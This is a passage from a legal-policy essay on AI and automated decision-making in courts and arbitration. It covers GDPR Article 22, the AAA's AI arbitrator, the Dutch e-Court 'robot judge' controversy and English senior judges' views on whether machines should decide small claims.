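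On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data-protection commissioner extended the reasoning to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A court's recommendation tool is such a system. If the software recommends €1,350 and the judge adopts its figure in almost every case, the recommendation could itself be the decision, even though she signs it.

Courts differ from banks in that a judge may not order payment because software suggested it, whereas a bank may refuse a loan because of a low score. The judge has to apply the law to the evidence, and her decision may match the software's suggestion because both are correct. The gap in protection is also smaller, since a judgment contains reasons and the loser can often appeal. These differences are a good defence for a judge who works through the file, but they help little when the reasons also came from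 the software.

The main difficulty is proving that a judge draws strongly on a tool. Following the tool in "almost all cases" means rarely overriding it, which on its own could result from either careful review or hurried approval. A trial like Wisconsin's, in which judges saw the recommendation in only some cases, would give a court better evidence.

### The limits of Article 22 in court

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people, including a carpenter who trades under his own name, but not companies. The two parties to a case may therefore have different rights over the same recommendation.

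EU or national law can also authorise an automated decision if it includes suitable safeguards. The CJEU left the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law had done this for credit scores. Spain's decree probably does authorise an automated declaration of finality, and its rules on tracing and reversing acts look like the kind of safeguards the GDPR requires. For assisted acts, however, the decree permits a machine's draft on the assumption that a person decides. If a judge approves drafts without considering them, Spain has no obvious law that authorises the result.

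Enforcement is weaker in court than elsewhere because, under Article 55 of the GDPR, data-protection authorities cannot supervise courts' use of personal data when the courts are acting in their judicial capacity. There is a good reason for this rule, since a regulator that could inspect how a judge reached her ruling could put pressure on her. But it means that Hamburg's commissioner could not apply that broad reading of SCHUFA to a Hamburg judge's rulings. The GDPR still binds the judge, but in practice a party would have to raise the point in the case itself or on appeal.

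Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, as part of a broader package on digital law. This would have made little difference to courts, because the list still included decisions authorised by law. EU governments then discussed a different version in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). That version appears to drop the rewrite of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that governments were still negotiating in late May. The omnibus that postponed the AI Act's duties is a separate law and does not amend the GDPR. The United Kingdom has already changed its own version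 of the rule.

### One tool, three answers

The laws disagree partly because they apply at different moments. The AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose, before a judge has used it. The test under Spain's decree is whether a competent person validated the final text. After SCHUFA, whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies depends on what people actually do with the output.

| Tool | Spain's decree | AI Act, under the draft guidelines | GDPR, Article 22 |
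|---|---|---|---|
| Program that declares judgments final | Allowed as an automated act | Not covered if it only follows fixed rules | Probably an automated decision, but the decree authorises it |
| Scheduler | Allowed as an automated act if it needs no legal interpretation | Administrative, so not high-risk | Rarely has a significant enough effect |
| Summariser of the legal issues | Covered if its text forms part of a draft ruling | Likely to be high-risk | Probably not a decision |
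| Triage tool that finds weak defences | No clear category | High-risk | A decision if its label settles who gets a hearing |
| Draft-order tool | Allowed if a competent person validates the text | High-risk | A decision if the judge draws strongly on the draft |

The program that declares judgments final shows how a very simple tool can fall outside most of the AI Act, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Germany's payment orders could therefore remain outside the Act as long as an ordinary program produces them, while a language model that produced the same orders would be high-risk. This distinction makes some sense because anyone can inspect a fixed rule and predict its result, but both orders would affect a debtor who has not opened her post in the same way.

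The Spanish decree does not clearly cover the triage tool. Deciding whether a defence has any substance requires legal interpretation, so the court cannot automate it. A "no real defence" label is also hardly a draft of a complex document, so it does not count as an assisted act either. One could read the decree as forbidding anything it does not mention, but a court under pressure might just as easily read it as permitting the tool. SCHUFA is a better guide because the label works very much like a credit score. If staff nearly always follow the label, the tool has decided who gets a hearing.

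Spanish and EU law conflict most sharply when a judge approves forty draft orders in an hour. On the narrow reading of validation, all forty are valid Spanish rulings. The court may also have met its duties under the AI Act, if its software is well designed and the judge has been trained. Yet under SCHUFA there is a serious argument that the software made all forty decisions without legal authority. EU law prevails over conflicting national law, but someone would first have to raise the argument, and to do so the café owner would need to know how the judge had handled hundreds of other people's cases.

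A claimant's position might be clearer if she were bringing a consumer complaint in a private scheme rather than a court claim. Point 8 of Annex III to the EU AI Act also covers arbitration and other out-of-court procedures with binding outcomes. According to the European Commission, the 2025 amendments to the EU's directive on consumer disputes also require that the parties be told of any automated decision-making and allow them to ask for a human to review the outcome. In court, the judge's validation of the draft formally counts as that review.

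## Machine decisions that the parties agreed to

People can privately agree to a process that a court could not impose on them. In arbitration, two parties hand their dispute to a private decision-maker, the arbitrator, whose ruling is called an award. A court will normally enforce an award much as it would its own judgment. Two arbitration schemes have let software make a large part of the decision. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which built the software that screens debt cases in Lancaster County, has offered an "AI arbitrator" for construction disputes since November 2025. In the Netherlands, the private organisation e-Court processed unpaid bills in bulk until 2018.

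### From a claim to an award

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) opened its AI arbitrator to two-party disputes that an arbitrator can settle from documents alone, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that this excludes cases that depend on whether a witness is telling the truth. Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025) reports that the AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert advice.

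Suppose a roofer wants the last $40,000 of his bill from a building contractor, who is withholding it because he finished three weeks late. Their contract allows him extra time for bad weather if he gives her written notice within seven days. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), he files a short description of the dispute online and pays $2,500. The contractor then has ten working days to agree to the process. If she refuses, the AAA refunds his fee.

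If the respondent agrees, the claimant has ten working days to send arguments and evidence, the respondent has ten to answer, and the claimant has ten to reply. Each side can request one five-day extension per round. The AI arbitrator summarises both sides' claims, exhibits and legal sources, and they can comment on the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's national list, and either side can object to the choice.

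The AI arbitrator then writes a draft award with brief reasons. The human arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of it before signing. The award is due five working days after the deadline for the parties' comments. Without extensions or a counterclaim, the steps with fixed deadlines take at most nine weeks, not counting the comment stage.

An American Arbitration Association fact sheet (October 2025) claims savings of more than 35% in cost and 20 to 25% in time for documents-only construction cases. These figures were forecasts, since the fact sheet came out before the service opened.

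### What the parties can correct

The AAA's process lets the parties, who know the documents best, check the software's summary of them before it drafts a decision. If the summary states that the roofer blames the contractor for the delay, when he actually blames the rain, he will see the mistake at once. He will probably also notice if it leaves out his best exhibit. This is an advantage over the Los Angeles pilot, where the bakery cannot tell whether the software found the email on page 212.

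The comment stage offers much less protection against a wrong inference from a correct summary. Suppose the summary accurately lists an email in which the roofer told the contractor, "Lost the whole week to rain, will try to catch up." Both sides confirm that he sent it. The draft award then rejects the email as proper notice because he did not ask for more time, and deducts $15,000 for the delay. Another arbitrator might find that any written report of the rain was enough to give notice.

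The whole case depends on that point, and neither side has seen the software's answer to it. The rules let the parties comment on the summaries but do not provide for showing them the draft. In California, parties who receive a tentative ruling can respond to it before it becomes final. After the human arbitrator signs the award, the roofer has ten working days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors.

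An agreed summary could even make the wrong inference harder to catch. If both sides have confirmed the facts, the human arbitrator has some reason to check less carefully, although the parties have confirmed only that the email exists, not what it means in law.

The AAA could show the parties the draft and give them a few days to respond. The loser would nearly always object, which would add delay and expense, but in a dispute over one email the objection might be only a page long.

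### How much the human arbitrator decides

Under the American Arbitration Association's rules, both parties, by choosing the process, consent to the AI arbitrator making a "preliminary decision". The association's fact sheet says the AI does not decide cases on its own. These statements can both be true only if the human arbitrator does more than approve the draft. An earlier version of the rules described the human arbitrator as "reviewing, validating, and finalizing" the decision. The February 2026 version added "revising as needed", which makes it clearer that the human arbitrator may disagree with the AI.

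The arbitrator has the power to reach a different result and comes from a list of experienced arbitrators, but it is less certain that she will study the file. The rules limit her to what the parties submitted but don't require her to read it before the draft, so she can start from the software's figure and may anchor on it. The five working days for the award must cover both the drafting and her review. The roofer's $2,500 pays for the AAA's administration and her work, and the fee is the same whether she signs the draft after ten minutes or spends two days rewriting it.

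Some construction lawyers are uneasy about the AI arbitrator. Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025), in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution*, describe it as "a finder of fact and law" and ask whether it can adequately deliver justice. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025) is more favourable and stresses that the tool is deliberately narrow and that an arbitrator supervises it. The phrase "a finder of fact and law" accurately describes the software's task, since drafting an award requires finding facts and applying law.

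The AAA does not appear to have published figures on how often its arbitrators change the drafts or how many cases the system has handled. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentioned a "first official case" in March, but the article was written with AI assistance and is weak evidence.

The service still handled only a narrow set of cases at the end of May, according to KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026). The AAA plans to extend it to other industries and larger claims, according to the law firm Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026). The rules already apply to every two-party dispute on the AAA's platform and do not mention construction, so they would need little change.

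### Bulk debt claims at e-Court

The Dutch scheme handled simpler disputes on a much larger scale. Eddy Bauw, a law professor at Utrecht University and a critic of e-Court, traces its history in *Geschillen als handelswaar* ("Disputes as merchandise", 2018). He writes that e-Court began in 2010 with rulings that were legally contracts, which a notary then turned into enforceable documents. The government objected that customers who had only accepted a company's standard terms had not knowingly and freely chosen this procedure. The professional bodies for notaries and bailiffs told their members not to cooperate, and e-Court switched to arbitration.

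Large companies had good reason to use e-Court, which charged €85 and accepted cases in bulk. The court fee for a claim between €500 and €12,500 was €476. By January 2018, 94% of health insurers had put e-Court in their standard terms, according to a figure e-Court gave the government for its written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 1802*, 2018). The insurers that used the service each sent it between 6,500 and more than 20,000 cases in 2017, according to the companion answers (*Aanhangsel van de Handelingen 1803*, 2018). Some of those cases settled before an award. E-Court would not tell the government its total because it considered the number commercially sensitive.

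The "robot judge" almost always allowed the insurers' claims because most of the debtors never responded, according to de Ruiter (2018), who reported on a public debate about it at the University of Amsterdam.

The nickname came from press reports in January 2018. Investico, a group of investigative journalists, published its findings in the magazine De Groene Amsterdammer, and members of parliament raised them with Sander Dekker, the minister for legal protection. They asked about one arbitrator who had reportedly said that he did not check the documents, never spoke to the parties and signed the rulings without looking at them. Dekker did not confirm or deny this, but replied that arbitration may take place electronically and that fully automating decisions without any judge was "a point of concern".

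A report by LOSR, an organisation of Dutch social advisers, also described e-Court's decisions as fully automatic. When asked about its algorithms, e-Court told the government that it did not profile people, but this did not settle whether anyone read the claims. Bauw wrote that outsiders could not check what happened inside e-Court. Several critics have made the serious allegation that e-Court ruled on claims nobody had read, but the official answers do not establish how often this happened.

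Bauw also doubted that the arbitrators could be independent. E-Court had a commercial contract with the company bringing the claims, and the company might not renew it if an arbitrator rejected too many of them. The arrangement was also one-sided, because an insurer could pursue a customer at e-Court over an unpaid bill, but the customer could not go there to claim for treatment the insurer had refused to cover.

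E-Court rejected these criticisms. It told Dekker that it did not depend financially on the insurers and that its arbitrators could act independently. When he sent parliament a critical letter in April 2018, e-Court issued a press release announcing the minister's "appreciation". Bauw took this as a sign that e-Court might not be willing to change.

### What made the consent real or nominal

The AAA asks for the contractor's agreement after the roofer has filed his claim. By then she knows what the dispute is about and can judge whether documents alone will present her side fairly. The process starts only if she agrees, but if she then sends nothing, the case continues without her.

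An e-Court debtor had agreed to arbitration when she took out health insurance, long before there was a dispute. Basic health insurance is compulsory in the Netherlands and 94% of insurers used the arbitration clause, so a customer would have struggled to avoid it even if she had read the terms. Once the insurer wanted to arbitrate, Dutch law gave her at least a month to choose an ordinary court instead. If she did nothing, her silence counted as agreement, much as an English defendant's silence leads to a default judgment.

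The AAA's rules state plainly that software will make the first decision. Most of the parties are businesses, and many will have a lawyer to explain the rules. E-Court's name suggested that it was a state court, and in its early years it also used the Dutch words for "court", "judges" and "judgment" on its website. E-Court maintained that its summonses, website and rules made clear that it was not a state court and that the customer could choose one. The parliamentary record quotes the father of a debtor called Dennis, who said they had not understood from the letter that they could still opt out. Even a customer who understood that this was arbitration would not have known that the arbitrator might sign the decision without reading the file.

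Neither scheme let the weaker party go to court without a possible cost. The contractor can turn down the AI arbitrator for free, but if her contract already requires AAA arbitration, the case moves to one of the AAA's ordinary procedures, not to a court. If the claimed saving of 35% is right, an ordinary procedure costs at least 50% more than the AI arbitrator. A small subcontractor that relies on the other side for its next job is also less free to choose.

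Under e-Court, debtors could face the extra cost before their month to choose had ended. According to the press reports, a debtor owed €133 for the bailiff's summons after two weeks, and the case started after three. Dekker said that this would breach the clause. He added that a bailiff could not charge the debtor for such a summons, because summoning someone to private arbitration is not one of a bailiff's official duties. E-Court replied that its software prevented cases from starting early.

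A debtor who insisted on a judge and lost would normally have to pay the insurer's court costs, including the higher fee. E-Court's low price therefore made asking for a judge a larger financial risk, though its defenders could fairly say that the low price helped debtors who owed the money.

The GDPR, which began to apply in May 2018, sets a stricter standard for consent. Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if the person explicitly consents, and she can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. Accepting an insurer's standard terms is hardly explicit consent to a decision by software. Bauw cites Taru Spronken, who thought e-Court's method was hard to reconcile with Article 22.

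| Scheme | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA's AI arbitrator | Yes, once the human arbitrator signs | Yes | There is no award | The rules do not require it |
| e-Court, as critics described it | Yes, and a court could make the award enforceable | Hardly, according to Bauw | If the debtor stayed silent, the case went on without her | Reportedly not, in at least one arbitrator's cases |

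Public courts might also limit machine decisions to cases where the parties consent, but they would have to choose which of these two kinds of consent to require.

### When the enforcing court is the last human check

Under Dutch law, an arbitral award can be enforced like a judgment only if a state court gives permission, as a government memorandum in the records of the Tweede Kamer explains. If the debtor had stayed silent and the arbitrator had signed the award without reading it, the judge who received the insurer's request for permission was the only independent person in a position to examine the claim.

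Dekker told parliament that even when the debtor does not appear, the court must apply the basic rules of fair procedure, look for unfair contract terms and enforce the limits on collection costs. But the statute calls for only a "summary" check, and judges did not all carry it out in the same way. Members of parliament asked whether the court in Almelo, which until recently had received most of e-Court's awards, approved them after a quick look. Dekker answered that it applied the statutory test, but that differences between courts were undesirable.

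If one insurer obtained 20,000 awards in a year and a judge spent five minutes checking each, the checks would take almost 1,700 hours, or most of a judge's working year. At thirty seconds each, they would take about a month, but thirty seconds is too short to look for an unfair term. The scheme therefore could not relieve the courts of much of their work if the final check was thorough enough to protect silent debtors.

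In April 2018, the judges who handle small civil cases decided to use the next e-Court request to ask the Dutch Supreme Court how closely they should check e-Court's awards. E-Court then withdrew all its pending requests. In June, the district court in Overijssel refused to enforce an award in a dispute involving e-Court's founder, her mother and a health insurer, because the arbitrator was not impartial or independent. The court also declined to put questions to the Supreme Court, as e-Court had asked it to do. When Bauw wrote in November, e-Court appeared to have stopped work entirely, and the Supreme Court had still not ruled on how closely judges should check its awards.

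An American court asked to enforce the roofer's award would have less to examine. American courts do not normally reconsider whether an arbitrator got the facts or the law right, so the mistake about his email would probably stand. The court could check that the contractor had agreed to the process and that a human arbitrator had signed. But under the AAA's rules, the parties may not call that arbitrator to testify, so they could not get the kind of evidence that decided *Pintarich*. The roofer can ask the AAA for documents from the case, but the AAA decides which ones are confidential, and the rules do not cover whether he can get the software's draft.

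Dutch judges have looked further in at least one other online case. GAVC Law's *Bitcoin online resolution award refused recognition and enforcement at Amsterdam* (2019) reports that an Amsterdam court refused to enforce a default arbitration award over a bitcoin investment, partly because the online proceedings had started automatically after 90 days. The court raised the problem on its own initiative, which is the only way such a check can help a debtor who has not opened the letters.

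## England's senior judges on where the limit should lie

Sir Geoffrey Vos sees "seemingly no reason of principle" to stop commercial parties from agreeing to use the AAA's AI arbitrator. He thinks a court would be doing something quite different if it imposed a machine's decision on someone who had not agreed to it. He explained this in Sydney in August 2026, when he was Master of the Rolls, the judge who heads civil justice in England and Wales (Vos, 2026, *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*).

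He was one of several senior judges who spoke publicly in 2026 about whether machines should decide claims in the public courts. They broadly agree that software may help a judge, but differ on whether it could decide small claims. Some doubt that a judge's approval is enough to make a machine's answer a human decision.

### The position statement of October 2026

Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, who was due to succeed Vos in November, issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It takes a "cautious but positive" approach, under which AI is to support judicial decision-making but not replace it.

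The judges' position statement sets out five core principles, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New Position Statement On Judicial Use Of AI* (2026). The first is that any use of AI must be consistent with the judiciary's duty to protect the integrity of justice and uphold the rule of law. The statement also has more specific rules. No AI tool may decide how a case ends or replace the judge's own reasoning and discretion, as Legal Cheek reported. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and remains fully accountable for it.

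Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep their data in the UK and have web access switched off. A central steering group, which includes Birss, considers new products and pilots. It is the "sole route for oversight" of AI tools, and judges also take their concerns about a tool to it. This should prevent individual courts from buying their own drafting software, as Los Angeles and Riverside did. But a group that oversees a tool's introduction may be slow to accept that the tool was a mistake, so somebody outside the group should also see the test results.

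The judiciary has already piloted AI for transcription, redaction, summaries, chronologies and document analysis. In the bakery's case, a chronology that left out the building manager's email could mislead the judge without determining the outcome. The ban on AI determining outcomes would therefore not protect the bakery, which would have to rely on the judge's duty to verify.

That duty assumes that a judge is responsible for every decision, but most County Court judgments are default judgments, for which usually no judge is responsible. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which the statement complements, applies to legal advisers and support staff as well as judges. But it is unclear whether a program that entered default judgments for the courts service would be doing "judicial work". If it would not, the statement's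 strictest rule would not apply to those judgments.

### What Briggs, Vos and Sales would allow

Lord Briggs, a Supreme Court justice, has worked on this problem the longest. In 2016 he proposed an online court with built-in "automated triage" for people without lawyers. By this he meant software that would help a litigant turn a grievance such as "the shelves fell down" into a claim or defence that the other side could answer and a judge could decide, not software that would sort claims into groups.

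Chatbots now do much of this work outside the courts, for little or no money. In *AI and Civil Justice*, a speech he gave in Oxford in May, Briggs (2026) predicts that this will lead to a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims. He thinks the courts will inevitably use AI to cope. Ten years ago the civil courts made a surplus of about £100 million a year, but it disappeared in the pandemic. He doubts that taxpayers will fund many more civil judges while the criminal courts have such a serious backlog, and he rules out raising court fees to keep claims down.

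Briggs says that whether AI should replace judges is a "democratic question" that judges should not settle. He guesses that the average taxpayer would let a robot decide a dispute over a second-hand kettle, but would want a human if the case put their home, liberty or access to their children at risk, or could ruin them financially. He bases this guess on discussions during his 2016 review, and accepts that the threshold is hard to define and may move.

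Vos goes further, predicting that AI will inevitably decide some cases in some places, perhaps starting with calculations such as damages for personal injury or the value of a shareholder's stake. He thinks people will quite likely come to accept machines resolving small disputes because it costs less. As evidence that people already accept some machine decisions, he points to eBay, which decides 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90% without human intervention.

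One of Vos's own arguments weakens the comparison with eBay. In a speech in spring 2026, he argued that the government may use AI to set someone's pension, but that a final judicial decision is the person's last chance to challenge it (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026). A decision by eBay is not final in that sense, and eBay cannot send bailiffs to enforce it. Vos would therefore allow machine-made judicial decisions only if the parties gave their fully informed consent, and only after Parliament had changed the law.

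Lord Sales, the deputy president of the Supreme Court, suggested in a November speech to a conference on AI and the legal profession that AI could act as a specialist first decision-maker whose rulings a human court could review (Hilborne 2026, *Sales*). He had planning, regulation and welfare benefits in mind, and he called low-value civil disputes "another obvious possible field of experimentation". He thought automated decisions in such disputes would be easiest to accept when both sides agreed to them, which leaves open the possibility of imposing them without both sides' consent.

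Part of the disagreement is about timing, since Birss's statement governs what judges may do now, while Vos and Sales were discussing what the law might permit later. But some senior figures are more wary of any move towards AI making judicial decisions. Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, called AI a "public trust" issue for the courts (Botsford, 2026, *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases*). Lord Sumption, a retired justice, thinks AI may manage and summarise information but should never replace human judges (Scottish Legal News, *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*).

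| Arrangement | Changes legal position? | Weighs evidence or interprets law? | If no human acts | Does the reviewer study the file first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool under the position statement | Not by itself | Sometimes, as in document analysis | The case waits for the judge | Not necessarily, since she can start from the output |
| Machine decision by consent (Vos) | Yes | Yes | The decision binds both parties | Nobody reviews it unless the law keeps an appeal |
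| Automated first decision with human review (Sales) | Yes, unless a court changes it | Yes | The decision probably stands | Only if someone asks for a review |
| Judge who approves AI drafts (the risk Briggs and Vos describe) | Once the judge approves | Yes | The case waits for the judge | Probably not |

### Delay as a denial of justice

The main argument for letting machines decide is that the present system already fails many people, and the right to a human judge doesn't help those who abandon good claims. The median wait for a small claims trial has reached 41 weeks. Briggs's 2016 review found that access to justice for small and moderate claims was very poor, because lawyers cost too much relative to the sums at stake and the loser might have to pay the other side's costs.

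Sarah Sackman, the courts minister, does not want City law firms to have the latest AI while the courts remain "stuck in the analogue age", according to *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister* (Rose, 2026).

Vos adds that it would be illogical to hold AI to a higher standard than people, since judges also make mistakes and have biases. That is a fair point about accuracy, although he acknowledges that most countries have not yet built the necessary models or tested them for reliability and bias. But his argument does not address Briggs's concern about loyalty. Briggs points out that judges swear an oath to do justice without fear or favour, whereas a few large companies, mainly American, own the AI platforms and owe the UK no such loyalty.

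Another, more ordinary remedy for long waits is to appoint more judges. The courts held 54,000 trials in 2025. If each extra trial took a judge a full day, including the reading and the judgment, and a judge worked on trials for 200 days a year, the courts would need 50 more judges to hold 10,000 more trials. Many small claims take much less than a day, so the real number could be lower. If the surge that Briggs expects multiplied the number of trials several times over, the number of judges needed would be far higher and the case for automation would be stronger. In either case, the public could be told what the extra judges would cost before being asked to give up a human judge.

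Better administration would help too. TLT's *Agentic AI In The Justice System* (2026) summarises a Law Society report, which found that the courts still handle more than eight million paper forms a year. AI had the widest support for checking that filings are complete, routing cases and scheduling hearings. These uses would have spared some defendants a default judgment entered while their defence was in the post room, but would do little for parties waiting for a judge.

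### Whether a later hearing cures a machine's decision

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which applies in the UK through the Human Rights Act 1998, guarantees everyone a fair and public hearing within a reasonable time before an "independent and impartial tribunal". Both sides of the debate over AI can rely on it, because it protects the right to a tribunal and excessive delay can also breach it.

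Vos believes that an AI can probably never be an independent and impartial tribunal, although he says that some people disagree. His view is more convincing on independence than on impartiality. A program has no friends or career to protect, but it could hardly be independent of the government if a department chose its settings. His view would be less convincing if judges controlled the settings.

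Sales's model avoids the question of whether a machine can be a tribunal, because the human court that reviews the machine's decision would be the tribunal. He pointed out that the European Court of Human Rights already accepts that specialist administrative bodies can make decisions if a court supervises them appropriately.

This reasoning fits planning and welfare better than the dispute over the café's shelves. A planning authority applies specialist knowledge and public policy, so a court has some reason to leave the first decision to it. Working out why two shelves fell off a wall needs no such expertise. It is an ordinary factual dispute between private parties, the kind civil judges are there to decide.

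Much also depends on what the later hearing involves. Suppose a machine orders the café owner to pay £1,350. If she can object without giving reasons, and the carpenter then has to prove his claim before a judge who looks at the photographs, she has lost little except time. The German payment order works this way. If she needs permission to appeal and has to show that the machine was wrong, the automated decision gives the carpenter a large advantage. The second arrangement is a poor safeguard, even though an official could describe both as "review by a human court".

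The judge should also decide before she sees the machine's figure, or she may anchor on it. The court could easily arrange this by leaving the automated order out of her file until she has reached a conclusion.

A hearing in any form does not help a defendant who never asks for one. English courts already accept that risk for undefended claims. Sales's model could extend it to people who have filed a defence and reasonably expect somebody to read it. A court could avoid this by sending every defended claim to a judge unless the defendant had chosen otherwise, but that would again require consent.

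Vos's argument about the last chance to assert one's rights supports keeping a human judge at the end of every case, though in Sydney he left open whether the law should always retain a final appeal to a human judge. If the law did retain that appeal, he and Sales would be fairly close. They might still disagree about whether a defendant must consent before a machine makes the first decision.

### When a small claim matters a great deal

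The small claims track already gives lower-value disputes a simpler procedure, and it would be unreasonable to prepare a £170 parking charge claim as thoroughly as a dispute over a £5 million contract. The question is whether AI could also decide these smaller claims in place of a judge.

Briggs's examples combine two measures of importance. The kettle is unimportant because it is cheap, while the loss of a home is important because of what it does to someone. In many debt cases these measures conflict. A parking claim for £170 plus costs is an annoyance to a driver with savings, but it can mean missing the rent for one who has nothing left at the end of the month. The amount claimed is therefore a good measure of what the parking company could gain but a poor measure of how much losing would harm the driver.

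A court could ask her on the response form whether losing would put her home or essential spending at risk, and anyone who answered yes would get a judge. Some people would exaggerate, but they would only get the human decision they are entitled to today. The question would not protect people who do not respond, so courts would also need better checks on undefended claims.

A limit based on value also treats claims as separate, though many raise the same legal question. If a parking company brings 20,000 claims for £170 each over the same wording on its signs, that question is worth £3.4 million in total, more than is at stake in most commercial trials. A judge should answer it first, whatever the courts decide to automate afterwards.

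Asking what the average taxpayer would accept raises a further problem. Most taxpayers probably picture themselves as the buyer of the kettle, but most small claims are bulk debt and parking claims. A majority could quite easily give up a protection for the defendants to those claims because it never expects to need that protection itself.

### Consent when the alternative is a long wait

Consent is the condition the judges come closest to agreeing on. Sales noted that Article 6 case law already recognises a waiver of rights if it is voluntary and properly informed. New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026) reports that Vos included when people should be able to consent among the "knotty, even existential" questions that society must answer quickly.

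The AAA asks for agreement after a dispute has arisen, whereas e-Court relied on insurers' standard terms, and only the AAA's approach is close to what Vos means by fully informed consent. A public court would face another difficulty, because it also controls how long litigants wait for a judge. Vos expects that litigants may prefer a decision in minutes to a wait of months or years. If the carpenter needs his money to pay for timber this month, an offer of a machine today or a judge in 41 weeks leaves him little choice. A government that wanted to save money could increase the rate of consent by letting the queue for judges grow. Consent would be more convincing if the courts had to keep the wait for a human judge below a fixed limit.

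Requiring consent also lets either side refuse, including a defendant who owes the money and benefits from delay, so the likely savings are hard to predict. If both sides agreed to have a machine decide a fifth of the cases that now reach trial, the courts would hold about 11,000 fewer trials a year. But if almost every defendant refused, the courts would have built and tested the system for very little benefit. A voluntary pilot would show how often both sides agree, and anyone who wanted a human judge could still have one.

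### Verifying everything and still saving time

Vos considers the line between machine-made and machine-assisted decisions the most difficult problem in this area, because AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can check it. He argues that a judge who receives a thousand machine recommendations at once is bound to end up approving them, because she will be short of time and under pressure to save money. Even at ten minutes each, checking them would take about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Sales similarly warned that the human reviewer could come to approve the machine's output without properly checking it, and that this danger grows as the machine becomes more reliable.

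The position statement forbids this kind of approval, since the judge must verify every output. Whether she can do that and still save time depends on what she already knows. Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023. He explained that he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one, so he only had to read what it produced. But a judge who receives a summary of 300 pages she has not read must read them all to be sure that the summary omits nothing important.

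A small claim might need half an hour of reading, an hour's hearing and half an hour to write the reasons. If the judge decides the case, has software write up her reasons and corrects them in ten minutes, she saves 20 minutes out of two hours. That is a useful saving, but she could save much more only by reading less or shortening the hearing, and that is how she finds out what happened. Briggs similarly thinks that using AI for tasks such as summaries, research and case management will not raise productivity by anything close to the amount needed to cope with the surge.

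The duty to verify everything is compatible with modest savings but probably not with large ones. The judiciary's pilots examined how much human checking different tools need, and the results might justify lighter checks on transcription than on document analysis, but the word "every" in the statement leaves little room for that. A court under pressure is more likely to keep the rule and check less thoroughly, and it would not detect the change from its override rate.

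Briggs and Sales both worry about judges who mostly review AI output. Briggs asks how well they would maintain their skills, and whether litigants who expect a human judge to decide would really be getting one. Sales fears that judges who stop researching, analysing and writing will lose their critical faculties, so that human checks are still required but people no longer get the training they need to do them. Legal Cheek's *AI risks de-skilling the next generation of lawyers, warns Supreme Court justice* (2026) quotes him as saying that, in the long run, people may "gradually lose the ability to know" whether the machine is wrong.

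His remedy is to train some lawyers, and perhaps judges, without AI and to invest more in a smaller group of experts who can supervise it. This is sensible, but it conflicts with his suggestion about low-value disputes. Simple cases are good for learning, and if machines handled most of them, new judges would get less practice at finding facts before they had to supervise a machine that does it.

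### Meaningful human involvement in UK data-protection law

UK law used to have the same Article 22 on solely automated decisions as the EU's GDPR. In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos said that, despite that article, society generally does not object to AI deciding matters such as pensions.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the earlier rule with a more permissive one. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally make such decisions, even ones with legal effects, if they tell the person affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. But a solely automated decision that uses sensitive information, such as health records, generally needs the person's explicit consent or a specific basis in law. Decisions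 on personal injury damages, one of the first uses Vos imagines for machine decisions, would depend on such information.

The Act does not specify how much time a person must spend on a decision to be meaningfully involved in it. A judge who read the café owner's file before adopting a draft would surely qualify, but one who approved 1,000 drafts in a day would struggle to show that she had been meaningfully involved in any of them. The café owner could then claim the safeguards for automated decisions.

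Data-protection law applies to courts. Sackman (2025) said in *Courts*, a written answer to Parliament, that the version of Microsoft Copilot supplied to judges had been through a data protection impact assessment. The new rules on automated decisions also appear to apply to courts. However, as in the EU, the regulator cannot supervise courts' judicial work, so a party would have to raise the issue herself.

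Data-protection law would therefore not prevent Parliament from allowing automated decisions in small claims, provided that people could contest them and reach a human. For now, the position statement is stricter because it forbids AI tools to determine outcomes even when the parties consent. But it is a policy that the judiciary can revise without asking Parliament.
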